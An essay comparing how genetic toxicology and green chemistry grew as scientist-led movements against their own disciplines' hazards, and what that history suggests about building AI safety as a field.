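# Genetic Toxicology, Green Chemistry and AI Safety: How Scientists Build Fields to Prevent Harm from Their Own Discipline

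## Two movements against chemical hazards, and why AI safety is compared with them

Genetic toxicology is the science of finding agents that damage genes and estimating the danger they pose to people. Green chemistry is the design of chemical products and processes that use or produce fewer hazardous substances. Genetic toxicology took shape in the United States around 1970 and green chemistry in the 1990s. Both started as campaigns by specialists who had come to believe that the ordinary practice of science and industry exposed people to harm, and who set out to change what their colleagues worked on. People in AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence, are now attempting something similar among computer scientists. Few authors have compared AI safety directly with either movement, so most of the parallels are inference. But the older campaigns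 have run long enough for sociologists to document where they succeeded and where they stalled.

### Mutagens, carcinogens, hazard and risk

A mutagen is an agent, such as a chemical or radiation, that causes lasting changes in genetic material. A carcinogen is an agent that causes cancer. The ultraviolet light in sunlight is both, because it alters the DNA of skin cells and some of those alterations lead to skin cancer. Many carcinogens are mutagens, but some promote cancer in other ways, such as by making cells divide more often.

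A mutation's effects depend on the cell in which it occurs. A mutation in a skin cell is somatic, so it may make a person ill, but their children will not inherit it. A germ-cell mutation occurs in an egg, a sperm or the cells that produce them, and it can pass to later generations. Ultraviolet light does not reach those cells. X-rays can, and so can some chemicals that people swallow or inhale, because the blood carries them through the body. Germ-cell damage might spread thinly through a population for generations before anyone noticed, and this prospect, more than cancer, first alarmed the geneticists.

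Sunlight also illustrates the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is the capacity to cause harm, and ultraviolet light has that capacity no matter who is standing in it. Risk also depends on the amount of exposure and the likelihood of harm, so a roofer is at greater risk than an office worker. With chemicals, the distinction affects who can act. Companies and regulators can lower the risk by reducing exposure through gloves, filters and disposal rules, but lowering the hazard means making a different substance, which takes a chemist. Laura Maxim, in *More than a Scientific Movement*, counts this shift in focus from risk to the intrinsic properties of substances among green chemistry's real novelties, because it gave laboratory scientists a power over pollution that earlier regulation had left to others.

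### Two short histories

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach, a geneticist at the University of Edinburgh, and her pharmacologist colleague John Michael Robson discovered through wartime research on mustard gas that chemicals can cause mutations. The sociologist Scott Frickel recounts in *Chemical Consequences* (2004) that for the next quarter of a century geneticists mostly used such chemicals as tools, damaging genes to learn how they are built and what they do. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), an attack on pesticides, introduced the American public to the idea that chemicals already in use might cause mutations. In the late 1960s a small group of geneticists took up the warning. They argued that chemicals in food, medicines and cosmetics might be damaging human heredity without anyone knowing, because standard toxicity testing did not include checks for mutations.

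These geneticists founded the Environmental Mutagen Society (EMS) in 1969. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which added mutagenicity (the capacity to cause mutations) to the testing requirements for new chemicals. By then the EMS had eight sister societies in North America, Europe and Asia. Allen (2005), reviewing Frickel's book for a medical journal, described genetic toxicology as a standard part of the testing the US Food and Drug Administration requires before approving a drug.

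Scientists who took part usually attribute the field to a convergence of accumulating facts, better techniques, groundwork by a gifted administrator named Alexander Hollaender, and public concern about the environment. Frickel thinks this account is seriously incomplete. He finds very little research up to the late 1960s that compared results across laboratories, and no network of researchers organised around mutation itself. They clustered around the fruit fly, plant or bacterium they worked with. Nearly thirty years of findings had not produced a field, and in his view it took a social movement of scientists to create one. The long gap after 1941 is good evidence that knowledge alone was not enough. It is weaker evidence about which of the other factors were responsible, because environmentalism, tighter research budgets and the geneticists' own organising all arrived within a few years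 of each other.

Green chemistry has a shorter history. The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 turned US federal policy away from treating waste and towards not producing it. In the early 1990s staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), among them the chemist Paul Anastas, began to promote chemistry that would serve this aim, first as "benign by design" and then as green chemistry. Presidential awards for such work followed in 1995, and a non-profit Green Chemistry Institute in 1997. In 1998 Anastas and John Warner published twelve principles for designing safer products and processes. Ten years on, the movement's output came to nearly 4,800 academic papers and 12,400 patented inventions, according to Howard-Grenville, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *If Chemists Don’t Do It, Who’s Going To?*

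Part of the growth in those totals must be existing kinds of research, relabeled. Specialists in catalysis and alternative solvents told Maxim that they had been doing the same work before it had a name.

Scholars also disagree about what prompted green chemistry. Howard-Grenville and colleagues treat it as a change that chemists started among themselves, with no outside trigger such as a new regulation. Jody Roberts (2005), in *Creating Green Chemistry*, places its origin in the 1990 act and the EPA, outside mainstream chemistry, and Maxim takes much the same view. The dates favour Roberts and Maxim on how the movement began. Howard-Grenville and colleagues' account fits better with what came afterwards, because no law obliged chemists to follow the twelve principles and advocates had to persuade their colleagues.

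### Where the evidence comes from

Frickel worked mainly from archives, journals, transcripts of congressional hearings and scientists' personal files, and also held interviews lasting one to five hours. He rarely used the interviews as primary evidence, and he checked them against documents or other people's accounts wherever he could, which was sensible because the events were some thirty years old. Most of his interviewees were academic or government scientists who had studied the effects of chemicals, and few came from industry. The book is therefore probably a better guide to how the movement's members saw the chemical companies than to how the companies saw the movement.

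Early social research on green chemistry focused on the field's leaders. Woodhouse and Breyman (2005) asked whether scientists and engineers doing their ordinary jobs can count as participants in a social movement, and concluded that green chemists, then a small minority of the profession, could. Roberts's doctoral dissertation from the same year examines how the leaders defined the field, wrote its history and taught it to newcomers, and draws on a research conference and a summer school that Roberts attended in 2004. Leaders' writings are good evidence of what they want a movement to be, but poor evidence of what happens in the laboratory. Two later studies looked at a wider group of chemists.

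Howard-Grenville and colleagues held 46 interviews with 38 people between 2009 and 2015. They found the first interviewees through the professional contacts of the chemists on their own team, which biases the sample towards supporters, but they held a last round of ten interviews with sceptics and with chemists who did not use the label "green chemistry". They also analysed 84 editorials and commentaries and built a database of 6,394 scientific papers. Maxim interviewed 34 American and 36 French researchers between June 2013 and June 2014, nearly all of them in universities or public research centres. All had declared that they worked in green chemistry. Even in this group, most of the Americans said that they ignored toxicology, the study of poisonous effects, which the founders had wanted every chemist to learn, and the French overwhelmingly thought toxicity was somebody else's job.

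### A theory of scientific movements

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and another sociologist, Neil Gross, set out to explain how such campaigns arise in general (Frickel and Gross, 2005). They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". Its core members share a more or less coherent programme that is contentious by the standards of their field at the time, and they organise to advance it. The movement lasts for a limited period, then either disappears or settles into something stable, such as a recognised subfield. Frickel and Gross also call these movements political, in the narrow sense that changing what counts as good work in a field also changes who gets posts, money and attention. A geneticist who wanted colleagues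 to test food additives, for example, was also arguing about whose research deserved support.

They then offer four propositions about when a movement emerges and succeeds.

A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high standing are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their field. They have a reputation and contacts they can use, and they risk less than a junior researcher would. Hollaender, for example, was the founding director of the Biology Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a large government centre for research on radiation and genetics, and he knew senior officials in Washington. After he stepped down in 1966, Oak Ridge kept him on as an adviser whose job, as Frickel puts it, was to organise scientists.

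Frickel and Gross argue that a movement is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources, by which they mean jobs, prestige and channels of communication as well as money. France's national research agency ran programmes in sustainable chemistry from 2007 to 2013. Their funding reached about 9 million euros a year, and they became the main national source of funds for French chemists. The green label spread with these programmes, and according to Maxim's interviews it "helps a lot to find funding".

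A movement's chances also improve when its members have more places to spend time with possible recruits. Conferences can work, but laboratories and graduate programmes are better because contact lasts longer. The EMS ran short courses that taught scientists how to test chemicals for mutagenicity, and green chemists have had a summer school.

Finally, success depends on framing, or presenting a problem so that a chosen audience sees it as its own concern. Around 1970 the geneticists tended to call their subject "genetic toxicology" when addressing toxicologists and pharmacologists, "environmental mutagenesis" when addressing federal science administrators, and older names such as "mutation research" among themselves. Frickel warns that they were never completely consistent about this. Howard-Grenville and colleagues found that advocates of green chemistry presented the same twelve principles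 as ordinary good chemistry, as a moral duty and as a practical aid with everyday problems. Each version appealed to chemists in a different role.

The propositions are all statements of likelihood, and none specifies how much money or how many eminent supporters a movement needs. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a commentary on the article, argues that Frickel and Gross list conditions that help or hinder movements but give little account of how particular institutions and networks bring a change about, so "general theory" is too grand a name. Frickel had studied the geneticists before he helped to write the theory, so their history can hardly serve as an independent test of it.

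Green chemistry is a better test of the proposition about high-status complainants, and the results are mixed. Maxim thinks the American movement fits it well, and cites Kenneth Hancock, who directed the chemistry division of the National Science Foundation and said publicly that every man-made environmental problem comes from chemistry. Roberts thinks it fits badly, because frustration among elite chemists did not start the movement and its leaders then failed to win over many scientists at prominent universities. Maxim and Roberts are looking at different kinds of standing. Hancock had a budget, and under him the foundation put $950,000 into an early call for research on environmentally benign synthesis. Roberts's evidence suggests that the movement lacked support from the chemists whose example other academics follow. An official can pay for research without making it respectable, so it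 would be useful to assess a young field's funding and its academic reputation separately.

### Fields between disciplines

Frickel calls genetic toxicology an interdiscipline, a field that sits between disciplines and is organised around a problem. Its members deliberately keep its boundaries open, so Frickel insists that it is not a discipline at an early stage. An American discipline usually has university departments, through which it controls the training and hiring of people with doctorates. Interdisciplines tend to be based in institutes, centres and programmes, which have less power and are less stable, but they can admit anyone who helps with the problem. The people who built genetic toxicology had trained in more than thirty disciplines and departments.

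Roberts applies the same word to green chemistry and says that green chemists have to be different enough to deserve attention, but not so different that other chemists cast them out as rivals. Green chemists say they will have succeeded when every chemist works their way and green chemistry is no longer a separate field. That outcome does not fit neatly with either of the two endings in Frickel and Gross's scheme. It also makes the movement hard to judge from outside, because a fall in the number of self-described green chemists could mean either that the movement has succeeded or that it has been neglected.

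A field of this kind has to deal with politics as well as with neighbouring sciences. Frickel describes the EMS as a boundary organization, the political scientist David Guston's term for a body that works in both science and politics and manages what passes between them. The society needed the trust of universities, government agencies and chemical companies, so it had to stay politically neutral, but it also wanted to change how the government regulated chemicals. Its officers handled this contradiction by presenting the society in public as a source of impartial information, while its members let their concern about everyday chemicals shape which substances they tested and which courses they taught.

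### AI safety and its parent discipline

Most current AI comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning is the parent discipline of AI safety. The newer field draws its people and methods from this established science and aims to make its products safer. The two are close enough that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research".

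*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) collects this definition and several others, and sorts the field's work into three groups. The first is theoretical work on the harms AI systems could cause, including catastrophes caused by systems that pursue their own goals. The second is the study of existing systems, for example through capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or behaves dangerously. The third is work on preventing harm, mostly by changing how developers train a model. Developers may, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data or reward the model for answers that human judges prefer.

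Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that there is no consensus on what counts as AI safety. They would include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and they object that many researchers in practice reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems. The council of the EMS had a similar argument in 1970, when some members wanted the society to cover more than genetic effects and others feared that this would dilute its purpose.

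None of these authors compares AI safety with the two chemical movements, so the comparison here is an inference from the kinds of work involved. A capability evaluation in AI safety is roughly like a mutagenicity test in genetic toxicology, since both are meant to reveal a hazard in a product that might otherwise be considered safe. Changing how a model is trained is closer to green chemistry, where chemists change the product itself. In all three fields, the people who warn of hazards have the same training as the colleagues they need to persuade, which gives them credibility but also ties them to the discipline's funding and habits.

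AI safety resembles green chemistry much more than genetic toxicology, though, because both respond to hazards created by their own discipline. Chemists made the substances that concerned green chemistry, and machine-learning researchers build the systems whose dangers AI safety studies. Many safety researchers even work for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. Geneticists, by contrast, warned mainly about another industry's products, such as pesticides and food additives.

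Luke Muehlhauser took an early interest in Frickel's work from within AI safety. He interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). Neither man mentioned AI in the interview. Muehlhauser summarised the theory and described its four propositions as a starting point, not the result of a comprehensive analysis of such movements. He also asked who besides sociologists might one day use such research to solve practical problems.

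Frickel replied that the theory, if thought of as "something like a recipe" for organising experts, was "still under development". He thought its most likely users were academics who wanted to change the direction of research in their field. In his view, ideas win when their champions build alliances and organise support, so a good idea is necessary but not sufficient. For these academics, the theory would correct a belief that many scientists hold and he considers largely mistaken, that the best new ideas win. He also wanted studies that compare movements across disciplines and countries, because a single case, however rich, does not generalise.

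Frickel gave the example of climate change. He said opponents of climate policy in the United States were the first to grasp the need for organisation, and built a movement that blocked meaningful legislation even though the scientists had good data and a theory to explain it. Frickel does not draw this conclusion, but if organisation can help a bad case succeed as well as a good one, a field's growth in members, money and journals is not evidence that its warning is true or that it has made anyone safer.

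## Judging when a warning can become a field

Even a sound warning can take years to produce a field. By about 1955 geneticists knew most of what they would need to argue that chemicals threatened human heredity. They knew that mutations are almost always harmful and that most are recessive. A recessive mutation usually shows its effects only in someone who inherits it from both parents, so it can persist unseen for many generations. Geneticists had also found many chemicals that caused mutations in laboratory organisms. Yet they did not found the EMS until 1969. Frickel thinks the field could have formed sooner, though he does not argue that it should have, and he asks what delayed it.

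### The warnings of 1950 to 1968

In early 1950 Joshua Lederberg, a young assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, was studying how radiation kills bacteria. He found that formaldehyde, hydrogen peroxide and several other common chemicals damaged bacterial chromosomes much as radiation did. On 15 March he wrote to Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations. Lederberg admitted that he might be exaggerating, but he suspected that chemical mutagens were as serious a problem as the careless use of radiation. He wanted the National Research Council, a national scientific advisory body, to look into it, because no existing institution could afford to test industrial chemicals on mammals. The letters appear in full in Lederberg (1997), *Some Early Stirrings (1950 ff.) of Concern About Environmental Mutagens*.

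Muller replied the next day, but nothing came of the exchange. He had already spoken to a colleague named Cleland, who would have had to propose the project to the council and did not want the council to raise a lot of money for "a wild goose chase". Muller hoped that the practical benefits would persuade funders to pay for research on mutation in general, whereas Lederberg wanted first to find out whether people were in danger.

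Five years later Lederberg tried again, arguing in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the genetic hazards of atomic energy were only one part of a much broader problem of chronic toxicity. He sent a copy to Detlev Bronk, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on those hazards, but decades later he could find no sign of a reply. Lederberg had left out the question of which agency should protect the public from mutagens because he feared that raising it would weaken the technical argument and take him beyond his competence. As a result, the letter gave no particular official a reason to act.

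Most geneticists who considered the question at all thought the danger was small. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in a 1954 textbook that the body would largely destroy such chemicals before they reached the genes. In 1960 Peter Alexander, a radiation biologist in London, complained in two popular science magazines that nobody had searched systematically for mutagens, even though researchers had already found several hundred by chance.

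The advocates then approached institutions. In 1962 Muller gave a seminar on chemical mutagens at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with little visible result. The Dutch geneticist Frits Sobels was no more successful at the World Health Organization a year later. Around 1964 Hollaender tried to start a programme at Oak Ridge, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which funded the laboratory, objected that its mission was radiation. "We got paid for radiation work", Hollaender said. He used a small travel grant to visit the University of Colorado, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Boston children's hospital, but none wanted to take up the programme. Chemical companies and two scientific societies also turned him down.

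These failures limit how much we can expect from Frickel and Gross's proposition about high-status complainants. Frickel points out that Hollaender was then at the height of his administrative career, so a lack of standing or contacts cannot explain the refusals. Lederberg had won a Nobel Prize by 1960. The geneticists had eminent critics among them for well over a decade before a movement formed.

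Another rebuffed warning had a different outcome. In December 1964 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, warned President Johnson's science adviser that mutagens which were not otherwise toxic could do serious damage before anyone noticed. His letter reportedly led the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to sponsor a one-day meeting in September 1966, where fifteen members of its genetics panel discussed the problem. James Crow, who chaired the panel, drafted a report. The NIH director twice declined to publish it, and Crow guessed that the director did not want to commit the agency to research he had not chosen. The report came out in a small magazine in 1968, but seven of the fifteen participants became charter members of the EMS in 1969.

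### Too few facts, or too little alarm

The argument that divided geneticists became public at a conference in Princeton in 1960. Avram Goldstein, a pharmacologist at Stanford, proposed ranking chemicals for testing by how many people were exposed to them. He conceded that data on the risk to humans were seriously lacking, but named caffeine as a leading suspect.

Sol Goodgal, a microbiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that scientists have a responsibility not to raise issues without a basis in fact. He said there would be a better case for raising the issue if someone showed that caffeine caused mutations in many organisms and under many conditions, but he thought there had been "too much said today on too few facts". Lederberg answered that nothing would happen without some excitement, at least among scientists. He also thought it "too convenient" to dismiss results in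 bacteria as laboratory curiosities with no bearing on human affairs.

Goodgal had a point about caffeine. The question was still unsettled enough in 1973 that the EMS's European sister society held a symposium on it. A movement that had built its public case on coffee in 1960 would have been open to ridicule for years. But Goodgal's standard was very hard to meet, because the decisive facts had to come from large studies in mammals. No institution would pay for those unless it believed there was a problem, and Goodgal did not want anyone to raise the problem until the facts were in.

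Lederberg's position has the opposite weakness. His claim that nothing will be done without alarm applies equally to hazards that do not exist, so it gives no guidance about when to stop. He seems to have been aware of this, since he had told Muller in 1950 that it would be unfortunate if their ideas were "improperly publicized". The most defensible course was close to Goldstein's proposal to admit ignorance about the harm, show that exposure was widespread, and ask for tests. A scientist could have made that case honestly with the facts available in 1960, and it would still hold if the first suspected substance proved harmless.

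More facts did not settle the dispute. Frickel finds that in 1968 scientists still had no direct evidence that chemicals that caused mutations in laboratory organisms posed a similar risk to people. Better knowledge of how species differ in breaking down chemicals may even have weakened the inference from laboratory organisms to people.

### Three explanations for the delay

That finding counts against the most obvious explanation, that geneticists acted once they gained the necessary knowledge. Their central claims were already old when the movement formed, although research in the 1960s strengthened their case and gave them better tests.

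According to a second explanation, geneticists believed that only highly toxic chemicals could damage genes and that people would be exposed to these only in an accident or a war. Frickel replies that researchers were publishing on caffeine, a mild mutagen that is not highly toxic, as early as 1950. He adds that mutation researchers generally ignored the pesticide DDT, although government chemists knew in the late 1940s that it was toxic and widely used. This reply is only partly convincing. A few papers on caffeine do not show that most geneticists had changed their minds, and Frickel's quotations from textbooks suggest that the reassuring belief was common. *Genes and Environment*, a retrospective on the Japanese mutagen society, gives a similar account, in which scientists long regarded mutation as a peculiarity of certain chemicals and left it to geneticists. The belief helps to explain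 why colleagues were indifferent, but not why their indifference faded around 1969.

The last explanation is that radiation took up everyone's attention. Frickel answers that research on chemical mutagens grew steadily through the same years, often in the same laboratories that studied radiation. This is true of experiments, but Hollaender's experience with the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that radiation money did obstruct an organised programme on chemical mutagens with its own budget and staff.

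### What changed in the late 1960s

Frickel himself attributes the movement to political opportunity, a term social movement scholars use for changes in institutions and among powerful people that make collective action easier. None of the changes he describes caused the movement by itself.

Money was one of them. In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission paid for essentially everything at Oak Ridge. It then began encouraging its laboratories to diversify, and in 1967 Congress restricted the commission's funds, which left Oak Ridge short of money from 1969 to 1973. Directors had to look for outside sponsors, and public worry about pollution made it easy to interest them in environmental health. By 1969, 14% of the laboratory's work was non-nuclear, compared with less than 1% at the other national laboratories.

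Marvin Legator also set up a laboratory for genetic toxicology at the FDA in 1967, although hardly anyone at the agency was interested. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences followed in 1969, with a remit broad enough to include mutagens. Senators Edmund Muskie and Abraham Ribicoff took up the issue as part of a wider concern with toxic substances, and Ribicoff later held hearings on it.

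The response was quick. Frickel counted conferences, workshops, new societies and similar events devoted to chemical mutagens and found fewer than two a year from 1964 to 1968, then twelve in 1969 and an average of thirteen a year through 1976. Index entries for chemical mutagens in the journal *Mutation Research* rose from 35 in 1968 to 361 in 1972. Lederberg (1969) remarked in a November *Washington Post* column that geneticists were speaking up "more and more pointedly" about genetic hazards.

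The order of events complicates the argument, though. The new environmental health institute had no mutation branch until late 1972, and a geneticist from Oak Ridge came to run it. Muskie's 1969 appeal to toxicologists cited a registry of mutagens that the geneticists had just created. The movement therefore helped create some of these opportunities, and Frickel accepts that movements create opportunities as well as use them. The budget pressure, the FDA laboratory and the public concern that followed *Silent Spring* came early enough to help explain how the field started. The senators and the new institute better explain why it grew so fast afterwards.

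Lederberg puts the turning point elsewhere, in the growing evidence that whether a chemical causes mutations might predict whether it causes cancer. Cancer harms people who are alive now, so it gets more attention than damage to their descendants. Events at Oak Ridge give his view some support. Chemical mutagenesis gained its first formal place in the Biology Division there through a programme that the National Cancer Institute co-sponsored in 1965. Muller had complained in 1950 that mutation research should not have to be "a tail to the cancer kite", but its link to cancer helped establish it. Lederberg's explanation is compatible with Frickel's, because that link gave well-funded institutions their own reason to take an interest.

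### Green chemistry's opening

The political opportunity for green chemistry came before the movement. In the 1980s the EPA had relied on ordering companies to control pollution, and its failure to manage chemical risks had damaged its legitimacy. According to Maxim, the agency responded by putting effort and money into preventing pollution at source. States with controversies over chemical waste had acted first. Massachusetts, for example, passed a law to reduce the use of toxic substances in 1989, a year before the federal Pollution Prevention Act. Officials now needed chemists who could design cleaner processes. Anastas and his colleagues already worked at the EPA, so they did not have to spend a decade looking for institutional support.

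In France, green chemistry got its chance to become a field only with the national research funding of 2007 and 2008. French chemists could have read about the American idea long before then, so a lack of money seems to explain the delay better than a lack of knowledge, though Maxim's study was not designed to separate the two.

### AI safety before and after 2023

AI safety also had early warnings. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes one from 1960, the year of the Princeton conference, in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that more capable machines brought the "dominance of the machine" nearer. Unlike the geneticists, people worried about AI organised while most of their parent discipline was paying little attention. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways in which the community developed and spread its ideas: online forums and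 career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Wealthy donors could pay for these without asking university departments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that this independence freed researchers from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths.

They therefore had people and proposals ready when interest surged in 2023. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes a rapid move from "a hobbyist interest of a few small communities" to global influence. The British government held an international AI Safety Summit that November, and a White House order on AI took up some of the community's concerns about computing power. Ahmed, a critic, worries that preventing extinction could crowd out work on well-documented harms such as discrimination in hiring. Her objection applies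 whenever such an opportunity arises, because the best-organised group then has a large say in how the problem is defined, whether or not its priorities are right.

Public opinion shifted in the same year. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Warnings about AI had been around much longer, but the rise followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let the public try a capable AI system for themselves.

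By late 2026 concern about AI was widespread. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys with differently worded questions, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Neither party has become closely identified with the issue, and 39% of adults trusted neither to handle it well.

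Powerful people also disagree about whether to slow AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier labs have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage. In Frickel's account, a split like this is an opportunity because it can lead some members of an elite to back a movement that challenges the others.

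It is less clear which kind of safety work the public would support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Support for regulation is therefore broader than support for research on autonomous AI, which many safety researchers care most about.

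Public opinion can also soften. Gallup found that American attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. American polls are also a poor guide to opinion in other countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future, so a field-builder elsewhere may face a calmer public.

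### Telling a closed period from an open one

Public alarm alone is a poor sign that a warning can become a field. Carson published *Silent Spring* in the same year that Muller failed to move the FDA to act, but the geneticists did not have their society until seven years later. The number of research papers can also be misleading, since studies of chemical mutagens were accumulating throughout the closed period.

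How institutions respond to a modest request from a respected insider is more informative. Hollaender asked funders, companies, universities and scientific societies, and they all refused. When refusals are that uniform, a more persuasive appeal is unlikely to help. The chances of building a field improve when an institution with money has a problem of its own that the field could solve, as Oak Ridge did when its budget shrank and the EPA did when its old approach failed. For AI safety, polls are therefore less informative than whether agencies and universities are creating permanent posts, and whether they would keep them if donors withdrew.

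What colleagues do after a meeting matters more than what the head of an agency decides. Nearly half the people at the meeting went on to join the new society, even though the NIH director refused to publish Crow's report. An advocate who judged by the refusal alone, which looked like another setback, would have given up just before the opportunity came.

In a closed period, scientists can choose between continuing to warn and preparing quietly. Warning did the geneticists little harm. Lederberg, Muller and Hollaender kept their reputations, partly because they asked for research and made few claims about proven harm. Scientists can prepare by developing cheap tests, reviewing what is known and listing sympathetic colleagues. The geneticists had done some of this by 1968, but AI safety researchers, who had donors to pay for it, did far more before 2023.

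Someone who mistakes a closed period for an open one may lose credibility by making demands that no institution is ready to meet. Alarm can also grow faster than the organisations that might direct it. After a violent attack in 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition. One attack is weak evidence for that, but the concern is reasonable.

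The opposite mistake, waiting too long, is harder to notice because the people who wait look prudent. They keep collecting facts while others write the rules and fill the posts, and the exposure continues. Nobody can reverse a germ-cell mutation once a child has inherited it. If chemicals had been as dangerous as Lederberg feared, the fourteen years between his letter to the *Bulletin* and the founding of the EMS would have harmed the public far more than a false alarm would have harmed the geneticists.

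## Recruiting colleagues from inside the discipline

By the late 1960s some institutions were ready to listen, but most biologists still had no professional reason to worry about environmental mutagens. Geneticists who used these chemicals thought of them as laboratory tools, and toxicologists could usually earn a doctorate without taking a course in genetics. In the 1990s, green chemists met similar indifference from colleagues who left toxicity to other people. Both movements gained recruits quickly, but only the geneticists kept tight control of their subject.

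### Founding the Environmental Mutagen Society

In the summer of 1967 Hollaender toured biology laboratories in Europe and spent much of the trip trying to convince pharmacologists, among others, that chemical mutagenesis mattered. The following April he and a few Oak Ridge colleagues held an informal discussion with three outside researchers. In September 1968 forty biologists attended a round table in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on practical tests and ways of monitoring human populations for new mutations. They decided to form a society, and a small committee met in New York in January 1969 and voted to establish it.

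Hollaender could travel and convene meetings because his advisory post at Oak Ridge covered "all international activities, symposia, and other outside activities". He had already helped to found the Radiation Research Society, and he knew the heads of funding agencies. Frickel gives more weight to his paid time and his contacts than to the forceful personality that participants tend to remember.

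Even so, Frickel thinks that someone less well placed than Hollaender could almost certainly have started the EMS, because it needed few resources. A hasty survey showed that colleagues wanted a society. Friends at a foundation gave 110 shares in the oil company Atlantic Richfield, and Hollaender's lawyer in Washington did the legal work. This helps to explain why Hollaender succeeded in 1969 after many refusals around 1964, when he was asking institutions to pay for a research programme. A society needed only a few dollars and some goodwill from individuals.

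The founders made joining easy. They set dues at $10 a year, and in the spring of 1969 they amended the bylaws to admit "other qualified persons" who shared the society's purpose and had relevant knowledge. Applicants did not need a graduate degree in genetics, so students, technicians and administrators could join.

They also sought members outside genetics. The society announced itself in journals of cancer research, nutrition and industrial hygiene, and told its newsletter editor to make sure that toxicologists and public health specialists received the newsletter. It encouraged members to publish in journals that toxicologists and pharmacologists read, and in 1971 it held a joint session with the Society of Toxicology on what genetics could contribute to toxicology.

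Membership rose from 87 in June 1969 to 276 in December and 452 by the following June. Frickel worked out where the 276 were employed, mostly from their mailing addresses, and did the same for the 24 officers and councillors of August 1970. His table accounts for only 270 of the 276 members.

| Employer | Members, December 1969 | Leaders, August 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, medical schools and hospitals | 119 | 8 |
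| Government laboratories and agencies | 63 | 13 |
| Private laboratories and firms | 53 | 3 |
| Public interest groups | 2 | 0 |
| No employer given, or not a scientist | 33 | 0 |

The members came from 31 kinds of department, including dermatology, entomology and food science. Forty lived outside the United States, and 55 held administrative posts. Paying $10 is weak evidence of commitment, but the range of departments suggests that the publicity had reached well beyond genetics.

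The leaders were much more alike than the members. Most had trained in genetics, and 13 of the 24 worked for government, compared with less than a quarter of the members. None came from a company that made chemicals or drugs, although 44 members came from industry laboratories. About 70% of the leaders were between 40 and 55 years old. Those in universities all had tenure, and all but one were full professors. Frickel concludes that this was not a revolt by young scientists.

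Research on chemical mutagens grew along with the society, though by less than the best-known figure suggests. Between 1968 and 1972, index entries for chemical mutagens in *Mutation Research* rose tenfold, while entries for radiation rose only from 45 to 84. But the number of articles in the journal rose only from 99 to 160, so much of the increase must come from more entries per article, perhaps because each paper covered more chemicals. Papers on the subject appeared in about 700 different publications over the same period, which is better evidence of recruitment.

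The jump in conferences, workshops and new societies from 1969 onwards needs similar care, because organising such events was the EMS's main business. The count is better evidence of the organisers' activity than of any change in people's views.

### What the geneticists told their colleagues

The movement took most of its arguments from Crow's June 1968 article, "Chemical Risk to Future Generations", a revision of the report that the NIH director had declined to publish. Frickel finds the article more like a political manifesto than a scientific paper, and it had a glossary in place of references.

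Crow described two ways chemicals might harm human heredity. Weak mutagens could slightly raise the mutation rate of a whole population, causing a decline too gradual to notice. Or there could be a "genetic emergency", in which a chemical presumed harmless turned out to be a powerful mutagen after many people had already been exposed. He asked for a database of chemicals, better tests, routine testing of new and existing compounds, and monitoring of people at risk.

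Mutation researchers already knew all this. But the article gave the future leaders of the EMS a common text, and for several years they repeated its arguments, often word for word, in lectures, magazines and congressional hearings. Frickel found that the core message of this material hardly changed between 1968 and 1973, while the emphasis varied with the audience.

The speakers stressed to geneticists that mutagens were no longer confined to the laboratory. One tallied the chemicals in food, including 1,077 flavourings and 30 preservatives. They also argued to specialists in other fields that genetics could help with problems those specialists already had. Legator, for example, pointed out that aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, causes mutations, cancer and birth defects, so anyone studying tumours or birth defects had a reason to learn the geneticists' methods. Frickel calls this tactic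 "frame translation" and thinks it best shows how a small group of geneticists built a field that drew in other disciplines.

They also appealed to conscience. James Neel, a human geneticist at the University of Michigan, and his colleague Arthur Bloom wrote that later generations would "pay the price" for mutagens released at the time. Lederberg told newspaper readers that biologists had a duty to measure the hazard scientifically as well as voice concern about it. The appeal was especially strong for geneticists because the people at risk were not yet born and few other scientists could detect the damage.

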